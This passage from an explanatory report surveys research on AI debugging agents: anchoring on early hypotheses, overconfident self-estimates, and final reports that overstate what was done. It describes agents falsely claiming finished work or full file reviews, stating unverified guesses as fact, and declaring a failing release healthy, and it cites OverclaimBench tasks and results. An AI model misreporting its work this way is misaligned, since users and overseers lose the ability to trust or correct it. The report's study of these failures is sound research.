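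A user can also supply the first idea. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5 includes a test in which a user quotes a subtly wrong command from a teammate and the agent has tools to check it. Mythos 5 was more likely than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct itself afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. In this test, the wrong suggestion mostly led to a failed attempt. It could do more harm in a task where a wrong command causes damage or appears to work.

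### Choosing the next query

Small differences in an early query can decide the outcome. Another ZooKeeper bug came with log files, and agents opened the important one early in both the successful and the failed runs. In the successful runs, they searched it for "Exception" and found the error that explained the failure. In the failed runs, they looked at particular line numbers or searched for messages about leader election, and found other, temporary errors instead.

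Three failure modes are behind what Jiang and colleagues call "tunnel vision". Slightly different commands lead agents to different evidence, agents rarely revise their first hypothesis, and they have no reliable way to check a diagnosis before they submit it.

The hypothesis an agent settles on depends partly on chance. When the researchers ran each agent three times on every bug, even GPT-6 Astra gave substantially different diagnoses across attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 19.

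Many agents never run the query that would distinguish between the hypotheses. In 64% of Kim and colleagues' runs, the agent skipped a relevant component or type of measurement, although its instructions listed them all. For example, some agents studied processor use but never looked at the network. In 27% of the runs, the agent relied on a single kind of telemetry.

An agent that concludes a fault spread from one service to another should examine requests that passed between the two. Lu and colleagues also found that agents had not done so in 68% of the Qwen failures and 54% of the Sonnet failures.

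The choice of query may partly explain why Sonnet did better than Qwen. Sonnet measured the resources of a named service or machine in 83% of its runs, compared with 17% for Qwen. Such measurements matter most for resource faults, and Sonnet identified 94% of those, compared with 75% for Qwen. The two models did about equally well on faults in web requests. They also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the queries made the difference.

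Lu and colleagues knew the true cause when they classified the 154 failures, so the hindsight problem from medical research applies to their work too. But they later used the same list of errors on a second set of incidents, this time including the successful runs. Wrong diagnoses had an average of 3.3 kinds of error, compared with 0.7 for correct ones. Hindsight may have widened that gap but probably doesn't account for all of it.

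### Reading the result

An agent can reach the faulty component and still name the wrong root cause. In one run that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent reached the faulty service around step 40. It returned to the original symptom without checking that service's measurements, then blamed another service that the fault had affected.

Lu and colleagues found that the agent stuck to an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it in 35% of the Qwen failures and 28% of the Sonnet failures. More often, in 62% and 86% respectively, it misinterpreted the telemetry, for example by confusing the service that made a request with the one that received it. This can reverse the apparent direction of a fault. In 44% and 30% respectively, it assumed that a silent service was healthy, although a service may be silent because it has stopped working.

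To measure how anchoring relates to accuracy, Riddell and colleagues used GPT-5 to label 3,073 transcripts with their sixteen reasoning failures, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 30. Anchoring was among the four clearest signs of a wrong answer, along with going in circles, choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to revise a contradicted belief. When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, a relative drop of at least 45%.

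These figures are correlations, and a difficult fault could cause both the anchoring and the wrong answer. Riddell and colleagues' category also includes neglecting alternatives, so we can't tell from their result whether agents did more harm by ignoring contrary evidence or by never looking for it.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that searching more widely is not enough to find the root cause. They told agents running Claude Sonnet 4 to write down a hypothesis for each type of measurement in 70 incidents at a bank. The agents examined data they had previously ignored, but they were not meaningfully better at finding the cause because they still misinterpreted the data. In the main study, Kim and colleagues saw this error in 71% of runs, more than any other.

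### Deciding to stop

Jiang and colleagues measured how often agents moved on from where they started. They counted a run as a "late recovery" if the files in its final diagnosis were not among the first two source files the agent opened. This happened in 26 of 124 runs (21%).

The word "recovery" overstates the result, because only nine of those 26 runs succeeded, compared with 71 of the 98 that stayed with one of the first files. Staying was often right, since an agent that opens the right file early has no reason to move on. The agents that moved on may also have had harder bugs. The figure may not apply to the newest models, because 103 of the 124 runs came from a framework that the main comparison paired only with two older models, GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini.

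An agent often stops because it has found a place where it can make the symptom disappear. Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at twelve bugs that none of their 19 agents had solved, although the fixes were short and simple. One was in Matplotlib, a graph-drawing library that doubles a figure's resolution setting on some high-resolution screens. When a user saved and reloaded such a figure, the library treated the doubled value as the original and doubled it again.

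The correct fix changed three lines so that the library saved the original value. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but then tried to prevent it by editing four other files. In ten of the twelve cases, the agent misjudged where in the program the fix belonged or how far it should reach, usually by treating the symptom. The agents had an apparent reason to stop, because their fixes ran and passed their own tests.

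In one of the twelve failures, the agent instead had the correct fix partway through the session and abandoned it. Revising a hypothesis helps only if the new one has better evidence.

A coding agent can also commit too early by starting to edit before it understands the code. Across the 19 agents, those that read more before their first edit fixed more bugs (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing fixed fewer (−0.78). But weaker models tended to edit sooner. Claude 3 Opus, for example, started editing at once on every task and fixed only 15% of the bugs. The correlations may therefore only reflect how better models work, and waiting might not have helped the weaker ones.

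Session length is a poor sign of premature closure. In Lu and colleagues' study, failed Sonnet runs averaged 38 rounds of queries and successful ones 31. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern when they compared each agent's failures with its own successes, but agents fail more on hard bugs, and hard bugs take longer. When they compared different agents on the same bug, the result reversed, with 44 steps for successful agents and 40 for unsuccessful ones.

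The framework also affects when an agent stops. Lu and colleagues compared frameworks running the same Qwen model. The three best let the agent keep querying as evidence came in. They averaged between 45 and 54 rounds and found the faulty service in 78% to 80% of incidents. Another, OpenRCA, committed to an answer as soon as it could produce one. It averaged six rounds and was right 47% of the time.

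Kim and colleagues ran all five models in OpenRCA and attribute the models' shared errors to the framework. Lu and colleagues' result makes that plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not test a second framework. For coding agents, the model now seems to matter more than the framework. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents with the same recent model but different frameworks had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of bugs.

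A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none if someone else relies on it. In a small trial on six bugs, Jiang and colleagues passed diagnoses to an agent that wrote repairs. The agent edited the faulty code in 50% of attempts with a good diagnosis, 11% with no diagnosis, and 0% with a poor one.

### A release that looked healthy

Anthropic describes a long session that combined several of these mistakes. An employee had turned on a change in the company's live systems and asked a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5 to monitor it. About six minutes in, the agent reported that the change looked healthy and that errors had not moved at all. An hour later, the agent still saw no reason to turn the change off.

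The agent had been searching for only one type of error while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated under different names. Its count of zero was to be expected whether the release was healthy or failing in some other way, much as high memory use could have come from either a memory leak or an exhausted pool. A quick search for all errors would have shown whether the release was healthy.

In the investigation that followed, the agent underestimated the number of affected requests by a factor of about 20 because its query missed requests that never finished normally. It later blamed the release for a third type of error, based on a claim from a subagent (another copy of the model that it had sent to gather information). The employee found this odd and asked whether it was sure. The agent then checked the times and found that the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the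 release. By the agent's count, the employee's doubts exposed a mistake three times during the review.

Anthropic took this case from a sample of 886 everyday uses of the model. It had Claude search the transcripts for clear, fixable problems and for mistakes that a competent employee would not make, then grouped the results. This case fell into the group for unverified guesses stated as fact, which made up 41 of the 886 uses, or just under 5%. Another group was work falsely reported as finished.

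The 5% figure does not measure the share of investigations that go wrong in this way. Some of the sessions probably involved no investigation, which would make the true share higher. Claude could also have missed guesses that nobody had challenged, or flagged some that were reasonable. Anthropic chose its published examples partly for their severity, so the monitoring session is not typical even of the 41.

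### Why short tests can miss the problem

Mythos 5 did much better on Anthropic's "lazy investigation" test, which was designed to catch this kind of carelessness. The agent receives a codebase and questions that look easy but require it to follow function calls through several files. An agent that guesses from a variable's name will get them wrong. Mythos 5 missed only one question, about the same as Opus 4.8.

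Anthropic calls its tests of thoroughness relatively simple "toy" evaluations and says that they are short, while the failures are most likely in long sessions.

Unlike in the monitoring session, all the evidence in the test is already in the files. An agent that reads enough of them will find the answer, and the answer won't change while it reads. In the monitoring session, new errors kept arriving, so a check of the first six minutes was little evidence about the first hour. The agent in the test is also given a specific question, which gives it a reason to look, whereas nobody asked the monitoring agent whether errors might be appearing under other names.

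Long sessions also give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so one that does very well on short tasks can still fail often on long ones. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of skipping each necessary check. It would complete every check about 90% of the time in a task that needs ten, but only about 13% of the time in a session that needs 200.

Early mistakes can also become assumptions. The monitoring agent first reported a healthy release at turn 146 of the conversation and recognised the mistake at turn 229. Between those turns, it was working partly from its own earlier reports. A test that ends after one answer can't show whether an agent would later question that answer.

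### When the agent cannot see the evidence

Most of the benchmarks give the agent access to the decisive evidence, so they mainly reveal failures to find or understand it. In a company's live systems, security rules may block that access. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) argues that missing access limits agents more than poor reasoning does.

Pinto followed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through eight database incidents over ten days in a system that sends marketing messages. An open-weight DeepSeek model handled about 79% of the agent's model calls and Claude Opus about 17%. Five of the incidents arose only when many operations ran at the same time. In all five, the agent started with a wrong explanation or a fix that failed.

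In each of those five, the agent also lacked evidence it needed. Databases use locks to stop two operations from changing the same data at once. A lock may last only a moment, and the agent could not see locks as they happened. During one incident, it had to write a monitoring tool and release it into the live system to see which operation was blocking the others.

In another incident, two operations deadlocked, each waiting for a lock the other held. The application's log cut off the error message before it showed which operations were involved. The database server's log had the full message, but the agent couldn't read it.

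The agent did better on the three incidents that did not depend on simultaneous operations. Its first fix held in two of them. In the third, the first fix relieved the symptom but left the underlying cause to be fixed later.

This supports Pinto's point about access, but the evidence of faulty reasoning by the agent is nearly as strong. Four of the five incidents with missing access also involved a reasoning error. In one, messages were going out too slowly, and the agent tried six wrong explanations. The real cause was a limit in a configuration file that the agent could have read at any time, although it would have needed live measurements to see that the system was reaching the limit. In another, the agent blamed a real problem from late September that was not causing the current failure.

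Pinto worked at the company, directed the agent during the incidents and later classified its errors alone. The study didn't compare the agent with one that had better access or a stronger model. Eight incidents from one system can't show how common either problem is elsewhere.

The report does show that the agent could revise its diagnosis when it got clear feedback. It eventually reached the right diagnosis in every incident, usually because a measurement or a failed fix had ruled out the previous one. Jiang and colleagues' agents, by contrast, often could not run the system to test their ideas, and they rarely moved on from their first hypothesis. Feedback from a live system can be slow, though. Each wrong fix that Pinto's agent shipped required another release, which took about twelve minutes, and then a wait to see whether the failure came back.

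The agent guessed wrong because it lacked access, but that doesn't explain why it presented its guesses as confirmed causes. It could have said that an explanation was untested and named the evidence needed to test it. An engineer could run read-only database queries for it, although a brief lock might have cleared before the result came back.

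## How well agents judge their own success

An agent can present a guess as a guess only if it has some idea which of its conclusions are uncertain. Researchers test this by asking the agent for the probability that its work is correct and comparing that estimate with the actual result. In most published tests, the estimates are much too high. They can still be useful, depending on the task and on when the agent is asked.

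### Where the number comes from

One way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask the agent for a figure, such as "85%", which it writes next to its answer as it would any other text. Matsnev (2026) argues in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that only this method suits most commercial models, because it needs just one run and no access to the model's inner workings.

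Token probabilities are another source of confidence estimates. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. A researcher can average these probabilities over a program, but the average mainly reflects how predictable the text was. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared short programs by CodeLlama that passed their tests with programs that failed. The average was 0.962 for the programs that passed and 0.956 for those that failed. The least confident tenth of the tokens separated the two groups better, at 0.703 and 0.651 respectively.

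Repeated sampling means running the same task several times and checking how often the answers agree. Eight runs use eight times as much compute, and the answers can agree and still be wrong. On some questions, Mehta and Datta's model gave the same wrong answer in all ten attempts.

The last source is the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded these for three small coding models working on command-line, database and Python tasks, then trained simple classifiers to predict success from them. In all nine combinations of model and task, one of these classifiers told successes from failures better than token probabilities did. The method requires access to the model's internals and past runs with known outcomes.

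### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 repairs and succeed at 40. Agent A gives every repair a 40% chance of success. Agent B gives 95% to each repair that works and 85% to each that doesn't. A's estimates are right on average but don't help a user choose which repairs to check. B's are far too high on average, but a user who noticed the pattern could identify every failure by its lower estimate.

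A is well calibrated. B has good *discrimination*, which means giving higher confidence to successes than to failures.

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. A researcher sorts the runs into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups, and computes

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |s − c|

where N is the number of all runs, n is the number in a group, s is the share of that group that succeeded, and c is its average stated confidence. The sum runs over the groups. Zero is perfect.

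The *Brier score* is the average squared error:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability for one run, y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the sum covers all runs. A lower score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

The *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every success ranks above every failure.

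| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: always 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Agent B: 95% or 85% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1 |

Mammen and colleagues found a case close to agent A. They converted one model's token probabilities on Python tasks into calibrated estimates with an ECE of 0.002. But the AUROC was 0.52, and the Brier score was almost exactly what anyone would get by predicting the model's overall success rate of 36% for every task. Estimates can therefore have a very low calibration error and still provide almost no information about whether an individual run succeeded.

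The Brier score is useful in training because exaggeration always worsens an agent's expected score. If an agent's true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 90% adds the square of the exaggeration, 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 0.57. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used this property to train a small open-weight model that performs household tasks in a text simulation. Each time the model acted, it stated its chance of finishing the task, and its reward depended partly on how well that figure matched the outcome. The model's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it succeeded at the tasks as often as before.

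### Before, during and after a repair

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on software agents. The test used 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of fairly large changes to real software, averaging 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded at 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 at 27% and Gemini 3 Pro at 22%.

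The estimates came from a second agent running on the same model as the agent doing the work, so each model was predicting the success of another copy of itself.

Before the work began, this second agent could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the transcript so far at the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it received the task and the finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and had read-only access to the patched code, but could not see the test results. In a second version of this final review, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs.

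| Model and success rate | Timing | Average estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, seeking bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, seeking bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
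| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, seeking bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Every average in the table is too high, and agents were much more often overconfident than underconfident. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of those for successful tasks gave a chance below 30%.

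For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, even though the earlier agent had less information. This is the study's most surprising result and its least certain. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. None of the three differences was statistically significant. If timing made no difference, three independent trials would still all favour the earlier estimate about one time in eight, and these trials weren't independent because the models worked on the same tasks. The firmer conclusion is that seeing the finished patch did not noticeably help.

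The agents' estimates fell as they worked. Claude's dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 37% and then 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Confidence fell by nearly the same amount on successful and failed tasks, and Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks that went on to succeed. A drop in confidence was therefore of little use as an early sign that someone should step in.

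### How bad is 77% against 22%?

Imagine a forecaster who says 77% for each of Gemini's tasks. On the 22% that succeed, the error is 0.23, and on the 78% that fail, it is 0.77. The Brier score is

0.22 × 0.23² + 0.78 × 0.77² = 0.012 + 0.462 = 0.474

Someone who says 22% every time scores 0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22², or about 0.172. This person can't tell a good patch from a bad one either, so the whole difference in scores comes from the inflated average estimate.

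Treating the average as a constant forecast is a simplification, because Gemini's estimates varied from task to task. Its measured score was 0.65, even worse than the constant forecast's. Varying the estimates improves the score only if they track the outcome, and Gemini's barely distinguished successes from failures (AUROC 0.51). A reviewer who gave 77 randomly chosen patches a 100% chance of success and the other 23 a 0% chance would also score 0.65. Gemini's estimates clustered near 100%, so its behavior may have been similar.

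For every model, predicting its overall success rate on every task would have beaten all the methods in the table. This would have scored 0.23 for GPT and 0.20 for Claude. A team can't know that rate before trying the tasks, but it can estimate it reasonably well from a record of its agent's past repairs. On this evidence, that record is a better guide than the agent's own estimate.

### Why reviewing the work can raise confidence

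Claude's average estimate was 17% at the three-quarter mark and 61% for the finished patches. GPT's rose from 47% to 73% and Gemini's from 67% to 77%. The reviewer of a finished patch saw only the tidy final code, not the transcript with its failed attempts and changes of plan.

Tidy code is weak evidence that a patch is right, for the same reason that high memory use was weak evidence of a memory leak in the checkout example. A capable model writes plausible patches whether or not it has understood the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch looks coherent 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Seeing a coherent patch should then raise a reviewer's estimate that it is right from 27% to about 28%. A reviewer that raises its estimate to 61% is treating the patch's appearance as if it were a test result.

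One task in Kaddour and colleagues' study was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent that assessed the task beforehand estimated a 45% chance of success, because the patch depended on an exact name in Chromium, the software the browser is built on, and the agent couldn't look that name up. The later reviewer judged that the patch's logic seemed sound and estimated 82%. The patch failed. It contained a name that nothing in the patch showed to be correct, and the reviewer didn't question it.

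Another possible explanation is that models favour their own work. In a smaller comparison of 25 patches, GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's. But Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets. Predictions were also unreliable when models agreed. Before starting work, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

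### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The reviewers lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points when they were told to look for problems instead of judging whether the patch was correct. For failed patches, the share of estimates at 70% or above fell from 72% to 45%.

A patch to the book catalogue Open Library shows how telling a reviewer to look for bugs can change its estimate. The patch added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the surrounding code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the new field before it reached the user. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed. Tracing the data was the kind of discriminating test that agents often skip.

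The averages could also have fallen because the prompt made reviewers more pessimistic about every patch. That seems to be all that happened with GPT. Its estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for those that didn't, so they became less inflated but no better at telling the two apart. Platt scaling, a formula that uses past outcomes to convert stated confidence into a realistic probability, improved GPT's calibration far more, cutting the ECE of the ordinary reviews to 0.01. But those reviews were so poor at telling good patches from bad that the corrected estimates can't have helped much in judging any particular patch.

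The prompt may have helped the other two models tell failed patches from successful ones. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failed patches and 8 for successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. The difference between failed and successful patches was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18). The bug-seeking reviewers also took about 23 steps per patch instead of 13 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, so some of the benefit may have come from extra reading rather than the prompt's wording.

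### Inflated scores that still rank well

AUROC depends only on the order of an agent's estimates, so halving every estimate would leave it unchanged. Reviewers can therefore still use inflated estimates to find the work that most needs checking, and in some settings this works well.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models answer hard research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. Final confidence averaged 65%, but the models succeeded only about 31% of the time. Their final confidence was still usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Token probabilities were worse at distinguishing the two, and repeated sampling was generally worse too, even though it required eight runs.

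A user could apply this with a simple cut-off, such as a final stated confidence of 90%. On average, 62% of all answers were wrong. Below the cut-off, 88% were wrong, and these made up 76% of all the errors. Answers at or above the cut-off are still not safe to trust, since roughly a third of them were wrong by the same averages.

The AUROC of stated confidence depended heavily on timing, and was only about 0.60 halfway through a search. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to agents changing direction, since confidence in an approach that the agent later drops has little bearing on its final answer. Agents changed direction less often on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

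These results seem to conflict with those for the reviewers of finished patches, who did barely better than chance. The most likely reason is that the agents had different evidence to judge from. An agent on Terminal-Bench has run commands and seen their output, and one that has found a web page matching every clue in a question has good grounds for confidence. The patch reviewers had neither the transcript nor any test results. No experiment has compared these conditions directly, and the models and tasks also differed.

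Matsnev also found GPT-5.1 overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66. Its confidence still helped distinguish successes from failures on some sets, but not all. When the model simply stated its confidence at each step, its final figure had an AUROC of 0.86 for online shopping and 0.85 for simulated household tasks. On copies of real websites, the AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than chance.

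A confidence score can also have a high AUROC without reflecting self-knowledge. Matsnev combined the confidence figures from all the steps of a household task by multiplying them and adjusting for the number of steps, which gave an AUROC of 0.91. Replacing the real figures with random numbers gave 0.92. Failed runs were longer, and the combined score tended to fall with length whatever numbers went into it.

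An agent may also rank its runs well just by recognising which tasks are hard. Hathidara found that the trained model could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had much more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising hard tasks is enough for someone deciding which of fifty repairs to inspect, but it doesn't help them choose between two proposed fixes for one outage.

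### Newer models

The studies with detailed calibration figures used either open-weight models or commercial ones that their makers have since replaced. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from their developers, who tend to test narrower behaviour.

Anthropic's overconfidence test for Claude Mythos 5 has two parts, both about a command-line tool that the model had not seen in training. In the first, the user asks for the exact command and the model has no way to look it up, so it should admit that it doesn't know. Mythos 5 did this every time. The second part involves a teammate's subtly wrong command, which Mythos 5 tended to run before checking. It scored lower on this part than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on a scale from 1 to 5.

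The newer model always recognised that it didn't know something when it had been given no answer, but did so less reliably when someone had given it a plausible one. The patch reviewers had the same weakness. The case with a plausible answer matters more for debugging, because an agent investigating a fault nearly always has some plausible explanation already, from a user, a log or its own earlier work. However, the test is short and simple, and a model that corrects itself after a failed command has at least noticed the error.

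Later releases don't show steady improvement. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had, in a surprising number of cases, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A better internal estimate would not fix that, because the model was already unsure and didn't say so. In September, Anthropic found that when Claude Mythos 5.1 answered factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In simulated work sessions, it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

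## How final reports claim more than was done

An agent may have no way of knowing whether it succeeded. Most of its final report is easier to check, because it describes what the agent did and saw, and the transcript records both. In 2026, several research groups compared agents' final reports with their transcripts and found agents claiming more than the transcripts supported. The rates ranged from under 1% to over 80%, depending on the task and on what the researchers counted.

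### Four kinds of unsupported claim

Yang and colleagues took their cases from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log. They started with 1,221 passages that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept those in which a user challenged the claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 claims.

| Category | Claims | Share | What the agent got wrong |
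|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | What it did, counted or saw a check return |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Which source, component or version the evidence belonged to |
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | How much of the task was finished or working |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Why something happened, or how a tool behaves |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

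Some misreported observations are miscounts. One agent created four to-do files and told the user that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, but the folder held 10. Others come from looking at too little of a result. An agent ran a code checker, filtered the output to a single line giving the number of files checked and the words "No fixes applied", and reported "All clean". The checker can print that line alongside errors, and a later run found an error.

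An agent misattributes evidence when it supports a claim with real evidence about something else. One agent pushed a fix and assured the user that it was "already on that PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to the main code). The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the merged code didn't contain it. Another agent reported that a live service was "deployed and healthy" when the new version had not started and the health check had examined the previous one.

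Agents overstate success in three ways, which overlap slightly. In the most common, with 110 claims, the agent reports the work as finished when part of it is missing. For example, a user wanted a web page to offer a dropdown list of domains. The agent changed one form, saw the program build without errors and wrote "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

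In 71 claims, the work fails under a condition the agent had promised to handle. One agent raised a search service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page always requested exactly 100 results, so the new default never applied.

In 56 claims, the agent treats an intermediate step as proof of the final effect. For example, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create tables and said this ensured the tables would exist. But the routine discarded every command because each block began with a comment, and the same errors appeared when the user restarted the server.

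In 25 of the 42 faulty explanations, agents presented an unproven cause as established, as in the case of the silent audio player. In the other 17, they stated a false rule about how a tool behaves. For example, one agent claimed that a completion message was missing because the program doesn't print it in a dry run. The user replied with dry-run output that contained the message, so the missing message was still unexplained.

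These proportions probably don't hold for reports in general. A user notices when a page doesn't work, but may never learn that the explanation for a vanished fault was wrong. Yang and colleagues also needed the agent to admit the error. Both conditions favour cases of overstated success and make faulty explanations look rarer than they are.

### How common unfaithful claims are, and what they cost

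To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one report from each where possible, which gave 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the preceding records, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, but not merely because a test was missing.

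At least one unfaithful claim appeared in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those contained two or more. The count leaves out claims that could not be settled either way, so the true share may be higher. It also gives a miscounted to-do list the same weight as a false claim that something was deployed.

The researchers found that after a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of agent running time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, but a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gap between an agent's message and the user's reply, so they don't count the time users spent reading, thinking and checking.

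Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these episodes, or 31% if the first complaint is left out, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. Yang and colleagues did not match the two sets of messages on whether the software worked, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been with broken software rather than with the report.

All of this follow-up work came from errors that somebody caught. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and wrote "Done". The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and asked about it. If the user had believed the agent, the log would show no follow-up work.

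### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents opened the files they said they had reviewed. A program can largely check this, whereas judging whether a fix works takes expertise and leaves room for argument. The paper's benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks, each with defects planted by the researchers.

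| Task | Material | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 files | 4, including storage of full card numbers |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure set-up | 100 files | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Decision on releasing a payments service | 221 files | 4, including a batch operation that checks permission for only the first account |
| Sign-off on a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 files | 3 incorrect proof steps |
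| Plan for a software team's next work period | 519 documents | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools and the four open-weight models in Claude Code. Every task was feasible. Even the largest would have filled only 76% of the commercial models' smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

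The instructions asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. A program searched each transcript and counted a file as opened if any line unique to that file appeared in a tool result, including a subagent's. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of unopened files and classified the report as admitting the gap, not disclosing it, or falsely claiming a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading.

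The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They disclosed this in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a full review in 409, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Gap admitted | Gap undisclosed | Full review falsely claimed | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
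| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
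| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The models' ranking depends on whether failing to mention an incomplete review counts against them. Grok-4.6's reports falsely claimed a full review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, by far the lowest rate, but they usually didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5's reports on incomplete runs always either disclosed the gap or denied it.

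Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but stated that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service but wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". The only defect it missed was in one of the unopened files.

Undisclosed gaps can be harder to spot, because every statement in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 files. A reader could easily assume that it had read them all, but it had opened only 136. In the proof task, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 once reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group it had left unread.

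An agent can do a good review without reading every file, just as a skilled engineer might search for risky patterns and read only what turns up. Even if that justifies the low coverage, the agent should not have told the user that the review was complete.

The measure of coverage is also lenient. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines. In one run that Smyth and colleagues counted as complete, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs but saw 57% of their text.

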